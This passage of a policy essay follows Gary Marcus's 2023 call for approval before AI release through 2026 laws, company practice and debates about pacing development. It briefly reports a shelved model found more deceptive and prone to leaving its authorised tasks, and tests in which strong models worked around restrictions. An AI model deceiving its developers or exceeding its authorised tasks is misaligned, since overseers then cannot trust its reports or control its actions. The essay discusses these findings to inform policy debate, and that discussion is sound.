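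If a company built a model that could do the work of its best researchers, it could run ten thousand copies to design the next model without having any users outside the company. This would hardly count as deployment under Marcus's threshold, but it might be the most important thing anyone did with AI that year. The company could have a much stronger model before outside experts finished reading the safety case for the old one.

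Fast progress also strengthens the argument about rivals. If AI research achieves in one year what used to take ten, a country that stops for a year falls much further behind. So if human-level AI is close, it is riskier both to leave research unrestricted and to restrict it. Marcus avoided this dilemma in 2023 by assuming that research was fairly safe, which was reasonable if human-level AI was 50 years away. If it is one or two years away, restricting release is not enough, and governments also need rules for how companies use their models internally.

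Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson from its incidents. In September it said that safety and security research needed to mature faster than models' capabilities advanced, and that this was one reason it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development. Coordination is meant to address Blumenthal's objection, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

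## What became of the proposal in law, company practice and Marcus's own views

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Neither these laws nor the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord.

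| Measure | Takes effect | Main requirements | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
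| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, audits, oversight by company boards | No |

These measures include versions of the registration and audits that Marcus described to senators in 2023. They leave out the licence, the recall power and the weighing of benefits against harms, and they have no real equivalent of a safety case. In a published framework, a company explains how it handles serious risks in general, but not why a particular system is safe enough to release.

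New York's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike a threshold based on user numbers, this one covers a rich company's new model before anyone has used it. But it would miss a small company whose chatbot suddenly became popular.

The Illinois audits come closest to the continuing checks Marcus wanted, but they are yearly, so they would come after most decisions about release. OpenAI, for example, planned to release one model in October 2026, dropped it, and released a successor in November. The incident reports should help outsiders notice harm sooner, but they cover only critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice.

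The accord is weaker than the state laws because it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Reuters later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Companies have influence over auditors they hire themselves, which is why Marcus wanted independent scientists. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

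Federal officials' power over individual releases is less clear. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called the White House's policy "entirely opaque" and complained that the White House had allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without public comment, although he thought the model was harder to monitor. If officials can refuse a release, they have part of the power he wanted to give an agency. But he also wanted outside experts to examine the evidence, which they can't do if the government reviews a model in private.

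### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed releases without being legally required to. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

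For about two months, Anthropic ran something like a deployment pause on one kind of model. A few chosen users had access while work continued, and the public later got a version with more safeguards. The main difference from Marcus's proposal is that Anthropic both set the conditions and decided when it had met them.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do, which is closer to the test Altman preferred at the 2023 hearing than to Marcus's threshold. That threshold would have been a poor guide here, because it would have allowed Anthropic to release an unusually good hacking tool to ten million people, including many criminals, without outside review.

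In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was closer to what Marcus had wanted Microsoft to do with Sydney, though OpenAI acted before the public had the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

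This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, even when it is racing competitors. But it is only one decision, and OpenAI could have chosen to release the model. Shelving a model also doesn't prevent the company from using it internally.

Some people who have worked at these companies do not trust them to keep making such choices. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the New York City Council on 5 October that the companies move fast, break things and fix them later, as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that they were intensely focused on safety. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, hoped the testimony would help members write legislation. Coxon's main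 fear was that humanity would lose control of AI, and limiting the number of users would do little to prevent that.

### A hundred patients and a billion users

Utah has come closer to a staged release, on a tiny scale. In October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

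The company needed the state's approval before it could start this pilot, which the frontier laws don't require. But in Becker's account, oversight loosens according to the number of patients, whereas Marcus wanted each step to depend on the results of the last one.

The stages are also too small to reveal rare problems. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 39 percent among the first 100 patients and about 92 percent among the first 500. The physicians would probably find a mistake that common by the end of the second stage, but they would probably miss one that affects one patient in 10,000. This seems acceptable for acne creams. The arrangement would be hard to copy for a general chatbot, because no company could pay doctors to approve every answer it gives to ten million people.

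Marcus set his threshold at 100 million users when ChatGPT had roughly that many. OpenAI (2026) said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, twelve times his threshold. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

These numbers make a staged release more important, and in one way easier. A company that switches all its users to a new model can now pass Marcus's threshold in a day. But OpenAI could run the ten-million-user stage by giving the new model to one user in 120 and leaving the rest with the old one. In 2023 a company might have complained that such a limit would stop it from growing, but a company that already has a billion users would lose much less by waiting.

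### From approval to boycott

After the Senate hearing, Marcus kept calling for approval before release, though he did not always base the requirement on the number of users. GeekWire reported that at his 2024 event in Seattle, he wanted a process like the FDA's for "a new form of AI that has considerable risks". A rule based on risk would have covered Mythos Preview, but it would have required someone to judge the risk first, which Marcus's original threshold largely avoided.

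In September 2024 Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley: How We Can Ensure That AI Works for Us*. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he complained that AI companies don't pay "a nickel" for the harms they cause, such as misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. He wanted the public to fight back.

His next statement on a pause was narrower. In June 2025, Marcus (2025) posted *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Despite the title, the post opens with "Not saying we should pause AI". The argument goes like this:

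1. An AI system that can't reliably follow rules can't follow rules meant to keep people safe.
2. Language models can't reliably follow rules. OpenAI's o3 could explain the rules of chess and still struggled to keep to them.
3. So perhaps society should pause the widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical areas until it follows rules much more reliably.

Marcus now wanted to restrict where people use a model rather than how many people use it. This is close to the strict rules on high-risk uses that Montgomery had proposed in 2023. It would not restrict a chatbot with a billion users unless someone used it for something like controlling a power station.

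One reader expected an argument for pausing development and found the title misleading. Another pointed out that if language models can't follow rules, the natural conclusion is to keep developing them until they can. A third wrote that people don't follow rules reliably either, and that institutions cope by having people check each other's work, which AI systems could also do. Such checking works well for ordinary mistakes, but less well if all the systems doing it share the same fault.

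Someone else asked whether AI research and data centre security counted as safety-critical. If they do, a pause on deployment would also restrict how companies use models internally, and Marcus's proposal would cover much of the danger it left out in 2023. The post doesn't settle this. Its evidence is also dated, since o3 is now several generations old. Anthropic's tests in 2026 provide better evidence for Marcus's view, because much stronger models still worked around restrictions.

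By 9 September 2026, Marcus wanted much more. In his boycott essay, he wrote that AI companies were, by their own admission, doing something incredibly dangerous without public consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan. He quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus himself doesn't worry much about extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

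He asked for restrictions on use, release and development, but not with equal firmness:

- **Use:** the public should boycott generative AI. He called this a last but possibly necessary resort.
- **Release:** companies should at least stop deploying AI that people can't trust, and stop giving it access to the internet.
- **Development:** companies should preferably stop building such AI as well.

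Marcus's wording on development is slightly inconsistent. He first wrote that it was time to "pause building (or at least deploying)" what he called incorrigible AI, but a few lines later he said that companies should stop building it, without the qualification. By "incorrigible" he meant AI that people can't trust or align with human values. AI safety researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for a system that resists correction.

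Marcus did not want to stop all AI research, and he opposed a permanent ban even on superintelligence. But since he thinks no system based on a large language model is trustworthy, the pause would cover nearly everything the leading companies sell. In May 2023 he told Hawley he didn't know that training the next model needed to stop, but he would now rather it stopped.

The change creates two problems for him. First, he wants companies either to make language models more reliable or to start again with a different kind of AI, but it is hard to test a fix without building a model that includes it. He would need an exception for experimental models, and someone would have to decide which models qualified.

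The other problem with a pause on building is foreign competition. In 2023, Marcus's answer to senators was that American research would continue, but that answer doesn't apply to a pause on building. He now says the United States should make a deal with China. That could work, but it is much harder than asking one country's companies to delay a product.

His technical alternative is also less clear than it sounds. Marcus wants "determinism" to be the central mission, and notes that no search engine has ever hacked a website on its own. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. Developers can already make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most likely next word, and this doesn't make its answers true. A search engine is safer mainly because it has little power to act, which supports Marcus's older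 argument about power and his new demand to cut these systems off from the internet. His position on internet access has hardened too, since in 2023 he told senators that letting these systems search the internet was probably fine.

Marcus turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in the government. He wrote that the senators had seemed to want to act when he testified, but that nothing substantial had come to a vote. A boycott needs no agency or vote, but eleven out of every twelve users would have to leave to bring OpenAI down to 100 million weekly users. A smaller boycott might still frighten investors or politicians, though it would penalise harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

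### The appeals to slow development

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to Marcus's original position. He proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be tested and audited, as airplanes are, and that their release be blocked or reversed if they are not safe enough. This amounts to approval before release and a recall power, two of the main things Marcus asked senators for in 2023.

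Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI objected that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies also addressed development when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

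Three days after Marcus's boycott essay, Amodei (2026) went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, though the industry as a whole was divided, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

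Amodei's evaluators would examine both finished models and how companies train them, a stage that Marcus's 2023 scheme left almost unregulated. But Amodei did not want training to stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. By then Marcus wanted a stricter policy than Amodei did.

Amodei also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a reasonable objection to the pause letter, but it does little to undermine Marcus's proposal of that year, which was meant to protect the public from weak and unreliable models while governments set up a way to review them.

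Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei saw it as a merit of coordinated pacing that companies would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. That may make an agreement easier to reach, but it is also a reason to want someone other than the companies to write it. Marcus had warned in 2023 that big companies might capture an AI agency, and under a voluntary agreement they would set the rules themselves without needing to capture one.

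Marcus's boycott essay came too early to be a reply to Amodei, and his later posts have been about other things. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed harms including deepfake pornography, phishing and a wave of hacks that October, and wrote that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment to society. He was applying the test he proposed in 2023 to the whole technology. But he gave the benefits only a few lines, mostly about an economist's doubts and friends who use AI for coding. He did not discuss science or medicine, which he and Rempel Garner had given as their reason for letting research continue.

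In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that investors had finally noticed that the industry's finances made no sense, and conceded that this had taken much longer than he expected. He did not mention a pause. If he is right about the finances, companies will have less to spend on training new models, whatever Congress does, but they will also have more reason to release models early.
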